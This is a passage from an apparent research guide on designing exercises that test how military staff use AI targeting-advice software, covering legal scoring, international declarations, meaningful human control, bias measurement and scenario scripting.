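A small change in the timetable can alter the legal question. If the bus leaves at 10:30, the second drone arrives seven minutes before it leaves, and a team that attacks at 10:17 has skipped a check it could have made with almost no disadvantage. If the bus leaves at 10:20, waiting for the drone may mean losing the target. Lawyers then have to judge whether waiting was feasible, but in either case the team could have searched the database in less than a minute.

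Designers can also borrow existing scenarios. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists workshops where the research institute UNIDIR took diplomats through realistic scenarios from its compendium, each with questions about humanitarian law. UNIDIR wrote the scenarios for autonomous weapons, so anyone using them to study decision support would have to add the staff who receive the advice and specify what information each of them can see.

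### Scoring lawful decisions

Some decisions have a clear answer. If the rules of engagement require two independent sources before an attack and a team approves an attack on the bus based on the software's label alone, the team has broken the rules, and a script can score that from the log. Breaking a rule of engagement is not always a breach of humanitarian law, though, because a commander may have imposed stricter limits for political or tactical reasons. The score sheet therefore needs separate columns for breaches of the rules of engagement and breaches of humanitarian law.

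It needs a third column for accuracy. Suppose a team sees the 91% label and approves the attack at 10:17 without any other check. The missile hits reinforcements in the version with soldiers on board and an ordinary bus in the other. In both versions the team sees the same screen and ignores a drone that could have arrived before the bus left. The outcomes differ only because the designers chose to put soldiers on the bus in one version.

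A bad outcome does not prove a decision unlawful either. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. The Soviet advance he feared never came, but the tribunal judged his decision on the situation as it appeared to him. If the designers removed the liaison report and the second drone, and every remaining source showed soldiers on the bus, a team could attack lawfully and still kill civilians.

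Humanitarian law rarely obliges anyone to strike, so a team that rejects every target nomination would let the reinforcements through and still have a perfect legal record. Researchers should therefore report military performance alongside the legal score.

Designers often can't write down the right answer to a proportionality question in advance. Suppose the soldiers are on board and nine people are in the queue. Whether the expected deaths of those nine people would be excessive depends partly on how important it is to delay the reinforcements, and competent lawyers may disagree. The usual solution is to have a panel judge the decision. Its members should assess whether the decision was reasonable rather than whether they would have made the same one.

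The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a suitable test in its 2003 judgement against General Stanislav Galić. The tribunal considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander therefore cannot escape criticism by leaving a report unopened. Panel members need a file showing what the commander knew when deciding and could easily have found out. The file should leave out what happened next, because people who know an attack went badly tend to think the result was foreseeable.

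Researchers can hide the hypothesis and the outcome from the panel, but they usually can't hide whether the team used AI. This is because the software's estimate was part of the information available, and its known error rate affects how far a reasonable commander would trust it.

Each panel member should judge alone before any discussion. The panel's makeup also matters. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian harm. A panel of only the force's own lawyers may agree more, but partly because its members had the same training.

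If five of nine members call an approval reasonable, the researchers should report five out of nine. Calling it "lawful" by majority vote would hide the most important thing the panel found. Percentages of agreement can mislead as well. Suppose two lawyers each find 80% of decisions reasonable and agree on 76% of cases. Judging at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

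(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

That is weak agreement, but kappa can be low even when scorers mostly agree, if nearly all the cases fall on one side. Researchers should therefore publish the individual judgements too. Readers need to know if AI advice appears to increase unreasonable approvals only when the outside lawyers do the scoring.

### What states have promised

None of the articles above mentions AI, but they apply to attacks planned with it. The newer texts that mention testing, training or automation bias are voluntary, and not all of them cover decision support.

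The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 governments have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to decision-support systems. Endorsing states say they should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also say testing should be rigorous, take place within well-defined uses, and continue throughout a system's life.

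A UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has worked on a narrower subject. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. That description excludes software that only advises a person. It may still cover a targeting system that can also fire by itself, even if a force uses it only for advice, because the group's chair said in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that what matters is what a system can do.

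The December draft came close to describing an exercise programme. It called for testing that included "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments, training for operators and the chain of command, and measures against automation bias "as much as possible". It said states "should" do these things in addition to their legal obligations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted the words about "legal obligations" deleted because it wants the text to become a binding instrument (*Box IV*, 2026).

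Negotiators then changed the text several times. The July 2026 version required testing in realistic and variable environments, according to the ICRC. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair, although delegates had officially stopped the clock and the talks ran past midnight. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the result as a non-binding text agreed by 128 states. The text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which are qualities a test would try to measure, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Planners who want to cite the clause on automation bias should check the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3,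 rather than the December draft.

In November 2026, the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

The voluntary text most directly about decision support is *Pathways to Action*, from the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. It states that decision-support systems should support human judgement without replacing it, and that human involvement should take account of training and fatigue. It adds that states should give users a structured period of familiarisation before operational use and keep audit trails. It also encourages both clear procedures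 for after-action reviews and table-top exercises to build confidence between states. It does not use the term "automation bias".

Counts of the A Coruña Declaration's supporters differ because states kept joining. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that 35 of the 80 states represented had signed when the summit closed on 5 February, but the United States and China had not. Later that month HCSS (2026), the Hague research centre that serves as secretariat to a related commission, put the number at more than 40. The Spanish foreign ministry's list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), names 45 states, still without the United States or China, and gives no date for its count other than "today".

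| Text | Legal force | Testing | Training | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Binding on its parties | Legal review of new weapons, with no set test method | Instruction in the law of war | Not mentioned |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Rigorous, within defined uses | For people who use or approve AI | A stated reason for training |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | None; later versions replaced it | Includes realistic simulations | For operators and the chain of command | Prevent and reduce as far as possible |
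| REAIM, *Pathways to Action*, 2026 | Voluntary | Robust, tied to defined uses | Structured familiarisation before operational use | Not named |

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews new weapons, under its own military directives. Whether customary law imposes this duty on every state is disputed. In the UN transcript of the September talks, Türkiye stated that each state would carry out the reviews mentioned in the UN text according to its own obligations.

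The Protocol does not define "means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether the phrase covers software that only advises. Woodcock reports Klonowska's distinction between systems that can carry a decision through to the use of force and systems whose output a person must act on. On a narrow reading, Article 36 covers only the first kind. On a broader reading, software that shapes whom a force attacks and how is part of that force's method of warfare.

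The broader reading is more persuasive for some programs than for others. A tool that schedules fuel deliveries is hard to describe as a means of warfare. Maven, which takes users from detecting a target to ordering the strike, is a stronger candidate because a review that examined only the missile would miss much of how the force selects its targets. Neither the Political Declaration nor the REAIM text settles the question. The Declaration suggests legal reviews as one way to keep military AI within the law, and the REAIM text repeats the treaty's wording about weapons, means and methods. States can review a decision-support system without deciding whether Article 36 obliges them to, and Article 57 binds the people who use it either way.

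An exercise can give reviewers evidence they would not get from the software's accuracy figures. It might show that trained staff, working at the pace the force intends, approve most of the wrong nominations without opening the source imagery. The software might still be lawful to use at a slower pace or with a mandatory second source, and reviewers could approve it on those conditions. The evidence applies only to the version the staff used. The UN group's December draft called for a new review when changes to an autonomous weapon significantly affect how it identifies or selects targets, and an update to a decision-support system can similarly change its errors.

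## Setting ethical and societal parameters

A commander can approve a strike on a lawful target, such as a bus full of enemy soldiers, and still have little control over the decision. Her approval is a formality if she has ten seconds to answer, does not know that the video is hours old and expects a reprimand for refusing.

Governments and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues cite Dutch government advisers who found no agreed international definition of the term, only a shared view that human judgement should remain. Exercise designers can work without an agreed definition by asking what a person needs in order to understand, direct and stop a use of force, and treating each answer as a parameter of the exercise.

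### Human control as a set of conditions

Time to deliberate is the easiest condition to vary. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings notes that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. But a longer deadline does not always give people more time to deliberate. An analyst who has ten minutes per target nomination but handles six at once averages 100 seconds on each. Exercise designers should therefore vary workload as well as the deadline.

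People also need to understand the system's limits well enough to tell when its output is likely to be wrong, though they don't have to know how a neural network works. Designers could brief half the participants on past failures, such as when the software misidentified parked buses as troop transports. They could then show everyone ten new images and ask which ones the software will get wrong. Participants who do no better than chance don't understand its limits, even if they feel confident that they do.

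People sometimes control an AI system by choosing its settings hours in advance. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this works only if those people can foresee the situations that will arise. In their example, a drone follows a preset route that avoids a village's sacred buildings but meets an unexpected funeral procession. In an exercise, the commander could set no-strike zones at 06:00, and organizers could introduce a procession outside those zones at 09:30. Researchers would record whether anyone revisits the settings.

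Independent information matters for control as well as for verifying targets. A colleague who has already seen the software's label is no longer a fully independent source, so exercise designers can vary who sees the label first.

A person has the authority to refuse a nomination only if their refusal stops it. In a badly designed system, the refused nomination might pass to the next person, or the software might nominate the same bus again ten minutes later. Designers can compare a rule that closes a refused case until new evidence arrives with one that lets a superior overturn the refusal without giving a reason.

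Refusing a nomination should be no harder than approving one. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a four-minute form, an analyst who refuses ten nominations in a shift spends 40 minutes on forms. Observers can also note whether commanders question refusals more sharply than approvals.

A one-day session can show how people respond to deadlines, briefings, second sources and refusal rules. To find out whether someone who often refuses gets a poor annual report, researchers would have to follow a unit for months and interview the people who refused.

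Even under all these conditions, people can decide badly. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* warns that human-control tasks often carry a high likelihood of deadly human error. Researchers should therefore report both how much control people had and how accurate the decisions were.

### Control spread over many people and machines

Before a commander sees a bus flagged as a possible target on her screen, other people have chosen the software's training images and set the confidence level at which it nominates a target, and an analyst has decided which nominations to pass on. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) uses the term "distributed agency" for a capacity to decide and act that arises from the interaction between people and machines. If Bode is right, a test of one operator at one screen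 can miss much of what determines the outcome.

Researchers can test the whole chain and vary the earlier choices. They might give some headquarters software that nominates targets at 70% confidence and others software that requires 90%. Bode suggests that armed forces map their practices along a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency. In an exercise, researchers could do this by recording who or what made each proposal, who could have changed it and who did. If the staff changed only two of the software's 60 proposals when ten were wrong, the software largely determined the outcome. Researchers could learn very little from two changes if all 60 proposals were right.

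The wider test also has limits, because researchers cannot observe choices made before the exercise, such as a contractor's selection of training images, which may have happened years earlier. They can study the effect of such a choice by giving two versions of the software to different headquarters, but only if enough headquarters take part. Tests of single operators are still useful for finding out how a deadline or screen layout affects one person's judgement.

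What researchers log during an exercise affects who gets blamed. If they log only the commander's final click, the commander can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a process over which they had little influence. The log should also show any data that was out of date and any refusal that someone overturned.

### Responsibility, distance and practice

A person can have control over a decision and still feel that the computer made it. Cummings argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. One of her examples is APACHE, hospital software that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it as one source of advice for doctors. Cummings worried that overworked staff who had often seen it predict correctly might let it decide, and then say the computer had turned off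 the life support.

She also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when they could not. A military planning tool she examined had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help icon, which she thought could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning.

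Researchers could test for a buffer in a single session by showing half the participants a map symbol for the bus and the other half video of the people queueing beside it. They would then compare how many in each group approve the strike and how many mention the queue in their written reasons. Cummings makes an argument about military interfaces but does not test it experimentally, so the result is hard to predict. Participants also know that nobody will die, which may create a buffer of its own, so a difference between the groups is more informative than how responsible either group says it feels.

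Designers can also vary who has to justify their decisions. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which some participants in a simulated flight task had to justify their strategies and results. Those participants made fewer errors of omission and commission than the others. In a targeting exercise, participants should have to justify approvals as well as refusals, because requiring reasons only for refusals would penalize refusing.

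The best team size is less clear. Cummings favours involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to feel less responsible in a group. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest sharing control among a team when the workload is too heavy for one person. Researchers could run the same case with one approver and with three, then ask each participant privately whose decision it was.

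*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a hypothetical case created with the British defence laboratory Dstl, considers a commander who orders a strike on AI advice based on flawed data about civilian movements. It says that developers, the armed force and the commander share responsibility, and that the commander is ultimately accountable. It also suggests that the software should emphasise the data's weaknesses and encourage the commander to pause. An exercise could test both suggestions by giving only half the commanders a warning about the data and a prompt to pause.

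Moral deskilling, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, takes longer to study than an afternoon's exercise allows. An officer who used to look for bystanders might get worse at noticing them after a year of reading the software's civilian count. Researchers who tested the officer only at the end of that year would not know how well the officer had noticed bystanders at the start.

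Researchers could test officers' judgement without AI software before their unit adopts it, and again without it after three, six and 12 months, using new cases of similar difficulty each time. They would need a comparable unit that keeps working without the software, because experience and fatigue also change officers' judgement. The same study could check whether a moral buffer, the sense of distance from responsibility that software can give its users, grows with routine.

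*Conscientious Centaurs*, a paper on autonomous weapons, describes research on the weapons' moral and psychological effects on users as sparse. Cummings cites a claim that excessive automation erodes skills, but an officer who gets worse at reading gauges does not necessarily get worse at weighing a risk to bystanders.

### Whose lives the scenario depicts

Scenario writers can unintentionally teach participants whom to suspect. If every man in a long robe turns out to be a fighter, participants who use robes as a cue will score well and may take the habit with them on deployment. Designers should therefore give civilians from every group ordinary reasons to be where they are. Someone from the region might point out, for example, that farmers carry long-handled tools to irrigation channels at dawn.

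Heijnen and colleagues list discrimination against particular population groups among the problems that military AI can cause. No armed force appears to have published its targeting software's error rates by gender, dress or region, so designers have to measure them for the version in the exercise. They also need to measure what people do with the errors. In this invented example, all the men are unarmed:

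| Clothing | Software wrongly labels as armed | Share of those errors that operators catch | Operators report as armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans | 4 in 100 | Half | 2 in 100 |
| Long robes | 12 in 100 | A quarter | 9 in 100 |

The software's error rate is three times as high for men in robes, and four and a half times as high after human review. To isolate the effect of clothing, designers can film the same actors in both outfits, with the same objects, movements and light. If they treated 100 clips of each outfit as independent samples, the final gap of seven percentage points would have a margin of error of about six points. With 400 clips of each, the margin would be about three points. Designers should count missed weapons separately, because software that overlooks armed women puts the patrol at risk.

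Drones can harm civilians even if nobody fires. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that drones can invade people's privacy and that visible drones may cause panic. In the bus scenario, the second drone that helps the staff verify the target also frightens the people in the queue. Designers could record how many hours drones fly low, how many families leave and how many market stalls close. They could then see whether the staff choose a higher altitude or a shorter flight that still gives them the evidence they need.

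Public acceptance is harder to use as a limit. Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence* describes a Dutch research project of the same name that aims to study how the public and defence personnel view military AI in different situations and over time. Researchers could show members of the public cases from an exercise and ask which uses of AI they would accept. The answers would show where an armed force might lose public support. However, public approval would not make an unlawful attack lawful, and Dutch respondents cannot consent on behalf of people who live where the drones operate.

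Several projects have already brought in outsiders. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group held a workshop in Canberra in 2019 for 104 people from 45 organisations, including civil society groups. For the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European combat aircraft programme, Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum with ministries, academics, NGOs and the church. The stated goal of FCAS Forum's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in FCAS* is to turn ethical demands into practical requirements and link them to the rules of engagement.

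Attending an exercise does not give outsiders power over the limits. Heijnen and colleagues warn that participants may lack time and money, or fear that others will co-opt them. Payment for their time, a right to publish dissent and a vote on when to stop the exercise would help. People who have fled the region depicted can contribute local knowledge, though their views may differ from those of people who stayed.

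The parameters might look like this, with ranges that designers would adjust for each exercise:

| Parameter | Definition | Example range | Who sets it | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deliberate | Time available for one case after other work | 1–10 minutes | Commander and researchers | Approval before the source film could have loaded |
| Understanding of limits | Ability to predict the software's errors | No briefing, or one with past failures | Developers and trainers | Predictions no better than chance |
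| Independent information | Sources that do not share the software's data | None to two | Scenario designers | The "second source" uses the same database |
| Authority to refuse | A refusal closes the case until new evidence arrives | Final, or open to review | Commander | A refused target returns unchanged |
| Cost of refusing | Extra work or criticism compared with approving | 0–4 extra minutes | Commander and independent observers | Reprimands for reasonable refusals |
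| Responsibility | Participants can give their own reasons and name who decided | One to three approvers | Commander and ethicist | The only reason given is the software's score |
| Distance | How directly users see the people affected | Map symbol, still image or video | Designers and ethicist | Users cannot say who was near the target |
| Moral skill | Judgement of similar cases without the software | Tests at 0, 3, 6 and 12 months | Researchers and trainers | A larger decline than in the comparison unit |
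| Unequal errors | Gap between groups in wrong "armed" reports | Limit of 0–2 percentage points | Outside panel and statistician | A gap clearly above the limit after review |
| Wider civilian effects | Disruption or fear apart from strike injuries | 0–3 hours of low flying a day | Panel with local knowledge | Staff exceed the limit without a recorded reason |

### From values to requirements at ELSA Lab Defence

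ELSA Lab Defence, which runs from 2022 to 2027, brings together lawyers, ethicists, engineers and military researchers. ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE* describes two risks the lab wants to avoid. Armed forces might use AI in too many situations without considering the consequences, or they might avoid useful AI because they fear it or know too little about it.

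The lab adapts several existing methods, including value-sensitive design, which means building human values into a technology from the start. Ivana Akrum, one of its researchers, sketched a version of the process in 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023). The team first identifies the values at stake through interviews, workshops, observation and existing rules. It translates each value into a norm and then into a design requirement, recording the reasons for each choice. The team then assesses the likely effects and revises the design before the system is built and deployed. After that, the team regularly checks whether the values have changed.

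For the bus scenario, a team might start with the value of protecting civilians. One norm could be that nobody relies on an outdated count of bystanders. The requirement might be that the software shows the count's age and prompts staff to update it after 20 minutes. Researchers could then compare a 20-minute limit with a 60-minute one and record how often staff approve a strike using an old count. Another team could reasonably choose a different norm, so a record of the team's reasons matters as much as the requirement.

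The lab also studies "team design patterns", reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. The Netherlands AI Coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (2024) describes one pattern that includes advice, an explanation, monitoring of the response and a decision. An exercise could compare a pattern in which analysts see the advice immediately with one in which they first record their own judgement. The lab has also held workshops with civil society and military participants, including one with NATO in London in November 2023.

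### TNO's feedback loop

TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation that takes part in the lab, has developed a more detailed procedure. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, apply it to one system in one specific context:

1. A government or other official body assembles a team of legal experts, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers, developers and NGOs, all with a mandate to decide.
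2. The team assesses how people using the system could cause unintended harm.
3. It defines the mission's goals and the values that apply.
4. It decides whether to express them in a "harm model", which can be a short list of rules or a mathematical formula.
5. It tests the system in many situations, for example by simulation, to see whether unintended harm stays below an acceptable level.
6. If people have meaningful control, the team can approve the system for that mission and check it periodically. If they don't, the team revises its approach.

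These steps are part of larger loops. Laws and principles guide the design, the design guides development, and both shape how people use the system in operations. Experience also feeds back into the earlier stages, so an incident in the field can lead to a new design or rule.

Elands and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imagined UN compound in a country fighting a civil war. Refugees are walking towards the compound while dozens of small drones carrying grenades approach. The commander uses her own drone to see where the refugees are and fires only at attacking drones that are not above them. Then she loses the picture from her drone. She can keep firing manually and risk hitting refugees, cease fire and let the drones attack the compound, or switch the defence system to automatic. In automatic mode, the system still receives her drone's data and avoids firing at drones above people,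 but it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

Ceasing fire protects the refugees at first. But once they begin to reach the compound, they have no immediate shelter, so the incoming drones endanger them too. The commander chooses automatic fire, which works for a while. Then refugees report that the insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village, and she has to decide whether to send her drone to look.

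Firing automatically goes beyond decision support, but designers could have the software recommend one of the three options and leave the choice to the commander. Elands and colleagues say that a person must take over when a situation falls outside the system's models, so researchers could introduce the rocket artillery as an inject and see whether the staff notice that the recommendation no longer fits.

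The team is a weak point because the government chooses its members and, as Elands and colleagues acknowledge, no established body can judge whether it represents everyone concerned. They also say the method is still being heavily researched. The UN case shows how the method could work, but not that it improves people's decisions.

### When values become numbers

A simple harm model for the UN case could count expected injuries. Suppose ceasing fire would injure four soldiers and no refugees, while automatic fire would injure one soldier and one refugee. If *w* is the weight of a refugee's injury relative to a soldier's, the scores are:

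Ceasing fire: 4

Automatic fire: 1 + *w*

A lower score is better, so automatic fire is the better choice if *w* is less than 3, and ceasing fire is better if *w* is greater. If refugees then reach the compound and ceasing fire would also injure two of them, the score for ceasing fire rises to 4 + 2*w*, which is worse than the score for automatic fire at any positive weight.

One objection is that such a formula loses the meaning of the values it includes. A weight of 3 does not express what UN troops owe to people who came to them for protection, and the formula leaves out fear and dignity. Cummings argues that formulas and mathematical models cannot easily capture a system's ethical and social effects, and Elands and colleagues themselves call moral models approximations.

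Numerical weights are still useful for identifying what people disagree about. Before the refugees arrive, two officers who accept the same forecasts could still choose differently because they weight refugees' injuries differently. After the refugees arrive, the weights no longer affect the choice, so officers who use this model and still disagree must be relying on different forecasts. Commanders make such trade-offs anyway, and writing down the weights lets outsiders challenge them specifically. The team can also rule out some options regardless of their score, such as any that target civilians.

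That reply works only for values people can state. Heijnen and colleagues point out that people often judge right and wrong by emotion and struggle to put their values into words. They suggest that written scenarios and virtual reality could help. Researchers could also ask people who have not seen the scores to rank the options and explain their reasons. If most of them reject the option with the best score, something important may be missing from the model. But if the team keeps adjusting the weights until the model's ranking matches everyone's, the score adds nothing to their judgement.

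## Building the scenario and the AI that people will use

Once designers have chosen a question and set the legal and ethical limits, they have to build a session that people can complete in the time available. To study how hurried drone operators respond to wrong "armed" labels, for example, the designers need to film the figures, write the radio traffic, and decide where the labels will come from and which ones will be wrong.

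### From the real task to a script

Designers start with a task analysis, a step-by-step description of how people do the job now. They watch qualified operators and ask them what they looked at, in what order, and what would have changed their minds. An operator might explain that she looks first at how a figure carries an object and then at how bystanders react, so the clips have to show both. If the clips show figures alone against a blank wall, operators may rely on the label because they have little other evidence.

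Running the task without AI shows which cases people already find easy. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues did this with 35 people and three simulated maritime scenarios, before adding an AI aid that models how experts decide.

Next, designers write down the ground truth. A government exercise template, the *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, has a section for it so that the people who run the exercise and those who score it share the same understanding. A study of AI advice also needs to record the earliest moment when a careful operator could have known the answer. The man may be carrying a shovel from the first frame, but if the blade comes into view only after five seconds, an operator with six seconds has one second to see it.

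The script then sets out each inject. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Event and Exercise Design* (2023), a manual for unit training leaders, this script is the "master scenario event list". Each line typically gives the time, a short description, who should act and how the information reaches them. Here are ten minutes of an invented session with two participants, a drone operator and a watch officer in the next room:

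| Time | Inject | Who receives it | Ground truth | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A man with a rifle crosses a yard, labelled "armed" | Operator, on video | Fighter | Correct advice |
| 10:04 | The patrol asks how much battery the drone has left | Operator, by radio | Routine question | Workload |
| 10:05 | A villager reports that farmers are clearing a ditch | Watch officer, by telephone | True | Independent information |
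| 10:07 | A man leaves a doorway with a shovel, labelled "armed" | Operator, on video | Farmer | Seeded error (false alarm) |
| 10:11 | A man walks past with a rifle half under his coat, with no label | Operator, on video | Fighter | Seeded error (miss) |

The operator can learn about the ditch only if they ask the watch officer or the watch officer passes the message on. Each participant therefore needs a sheet listing what they know at the start, what their screen shows and whom they can contact. Staff who play the villager or the patrol also need a sheet, listing what they may reveal and when. In *When robots reshape teams*, a search-and-rescue experiment, the navigator gave directions only when a teammate asked a set question. This made the same information available to every team, but a real navigator would probably speak up unprompted.

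The U.S. Marine Corps wants its storylines to lead people to "decide and act in a predictable manner", because a unit that departs from the plan may never practise the skill it was meant to learn. In a study of decisions, designers should make sure that people face the decision without steering them towards an answer. If the patrol reports gunfire just as the wrong label appears, the report also pushes the operator towards "armed", and researchers can't attribute the answer to the label alone.

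Designers also have to plan for choices the script doesn't cover. If an operator asks for a second drone and the controller improvises, one operator may get it in a minute and the next in five. A written rule, such as "a second drone arrives after 90 seconds", keeps the sessions comparable.

Filler events are more controversial. In *Scenario Design*, a 2006 NATO lecture, Little told exercise writers to tie every incident to a training objective and objected to "noise" that only keeps staff busy. That is good advice for training, but in a study of seeded errors it could reveal the purpose, because participants who notice that every event is a test may suspect every label of being wrong. A real patrol might well ask the battery question at 10:04, even though it has no training value. Little also warned that scripts often concentrate on operations staff. In a headquarters exercise, that would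 give other sections more time to check the AI's output than they would have in a war.

Time pressure should come from the scenario. For example, a patrol might reach a corner in six seconds whether or not the operator has answered, which is closer to the job than a countdown clock on the screen. Designers can choose the time limit by testing several on operators who don't see the AI's labels. At a suitable limit, these operators do better than chance but still get some clips wrong, so they have useful judgement to set against a wrong label and advice can still improve their accuracy.

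Longer tasks are harder to fit into an experiment. *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (Wong, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) points out that experiments on planning would take weeks if they used realistic timelines. Designers can shorten the waits between decisions and still give people a realistic amount of time to make each one, but then they will not learn how operators behave four hours into a dull watch.

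Before the main study, designers run the whole session with a few people who will not be in the study itself. They check that the labels appear on time, that participants can hear the radio and that the logs match what happened. Afterwards they ask these participants what they thought the study was about. If most say it was about spotting fake labels, the script needs more ordinary events or fewer errors.

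A pilot with ten people is enough to find most faults in a script but too small to predict the main study's result. If two of the ten follow a wrong label, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Designers should not change the script after the pilot, because a change halfway through the main study would split it into two smaller studies.

### Realism where the decision needs it

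A scenario has to be realistic in the details that affect the decision. In the case of the man with the shovel, these include the sharpness of the video, the camera angle and how he holds the shovel, but probably not the leaves on the trees. To test a detail, designers can ask whether a qualified operator might decide differently without it. By that standard, a half-second delay in the video link can matter more than the quality of the graphics.

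Two of the US Army Research Laboratory's test-beds show how the decision being simulated determines what a scenario should include. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director’s Future Ventures (FY21)*, describe Simple Yeho, which has map layers for roads, foliage and elevation because its AI recommends routes to a platoon commander. Their own test-bed, ARL Battlespace, is a wargame for teams of people and AI agents that leaves out local terrain so that decisions about cooperation and deception come up more often. The Army built ARL Battlespace mainly to develop AI, but the same reasoning applies to studies of people.

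A realistic scenario also needs a realistic mix of cases. If half the figures in the clips carry weapons, when only one in 50 might on a real patrol, participants learn to expect weapons and every "armed" label looks believable.

Wong and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, write that people easily "solve" a scenario with too little realism, but that realistic locations can make the scenario classified, which limits who may take part. They propose three versions: an open one about a disaster-relief mission, a restricted one about defending a base in realistic geography with hypothetical Navy resources, and a classified one using scenarios from the Navy's own schools. Researchers can use the relief mission to test whether people notice an outdated map, but not how they respond to an enemy trying to deceive them.

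### Where the AI's output comes from

Participants can use the real system, see recorded output, or interact with a person or script they believe is an AI (the Wizard-of-Oz method).

Researchers need the real system to reproduce its mistakes and response times, including when people use it in ways nobody foresaw. Price and colleagues used a working assistant in their site-defence study. However, participants may not all get the same advice. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, note that generative AI can produce different answers to the same input, so researchers may blame the screen design for a problem that came from the model. They recommend logging delays and hallucinations (plausible but false outputs).

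Even the real system can mislead researchers when they use it in a simulator. Software trained on real drone video may do much worse, or much better, on computer-generated figures, so its error rate in the simulator is weak evidence of its error rate in service.

With recorded output, researchers run the clips through the system beforehand, or write the labels by hand, and show everyone the same result. Every operator who sees the shovel at 10:07 sees the same box at the same moment. The method suits short video clips. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that used such clips. The method fails when participants can change what happens. If an operator turns the camera, the recorded box no longer fits the figure. An operator who asks why the software produced the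 label "armed" can get only a prepared answer.

Researchers can also copy the interface of a fielded system. *Black Box Warfare* rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. For such a result to apply to the real aid, the replica's advice also has to be right and wrong in similar situations, which copying the interface does not ensure.

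*On LLM Wizards* (2024) explains that the Wizard-of-Oz method lets researchers test a system that would be too expensive to build, or that nobody yet knows how to build. Usually, a hidden person, the "wizard", controls the supposed AI. Unlike a recording, the wizard can answer unexpected questions. However, Park and colleagues note that wizards can reply slowly and have gaps in their expertise. They also cite earlier research showing that machine-learning errors are hard to simulate realistically. The wizard's own mistakes may be of a different kind. A tired wizard might overlook a man in the shadows, whereas image software might mistake a pattern of fence posts for a rifle.

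A script makes wizards, the hidden operators who simulate an AI, more consistent. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral choices, the operator played recorded messages in a robotic voice in a set order. Some messages gave only a decision, and others added a brief philosophical reason. The recordings fixed the wording, but the operator could still time each message to suit the conversation. The researchers told participants afterwards that the AI had been simulated.

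*On LLM Wizards* tests a language model in the wizard's role. The model can talk freely, but its output is unpredictable, a problem that a script avoids. In *Vero*, Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) offer a version of the Wizard of Oz method for remote teams.

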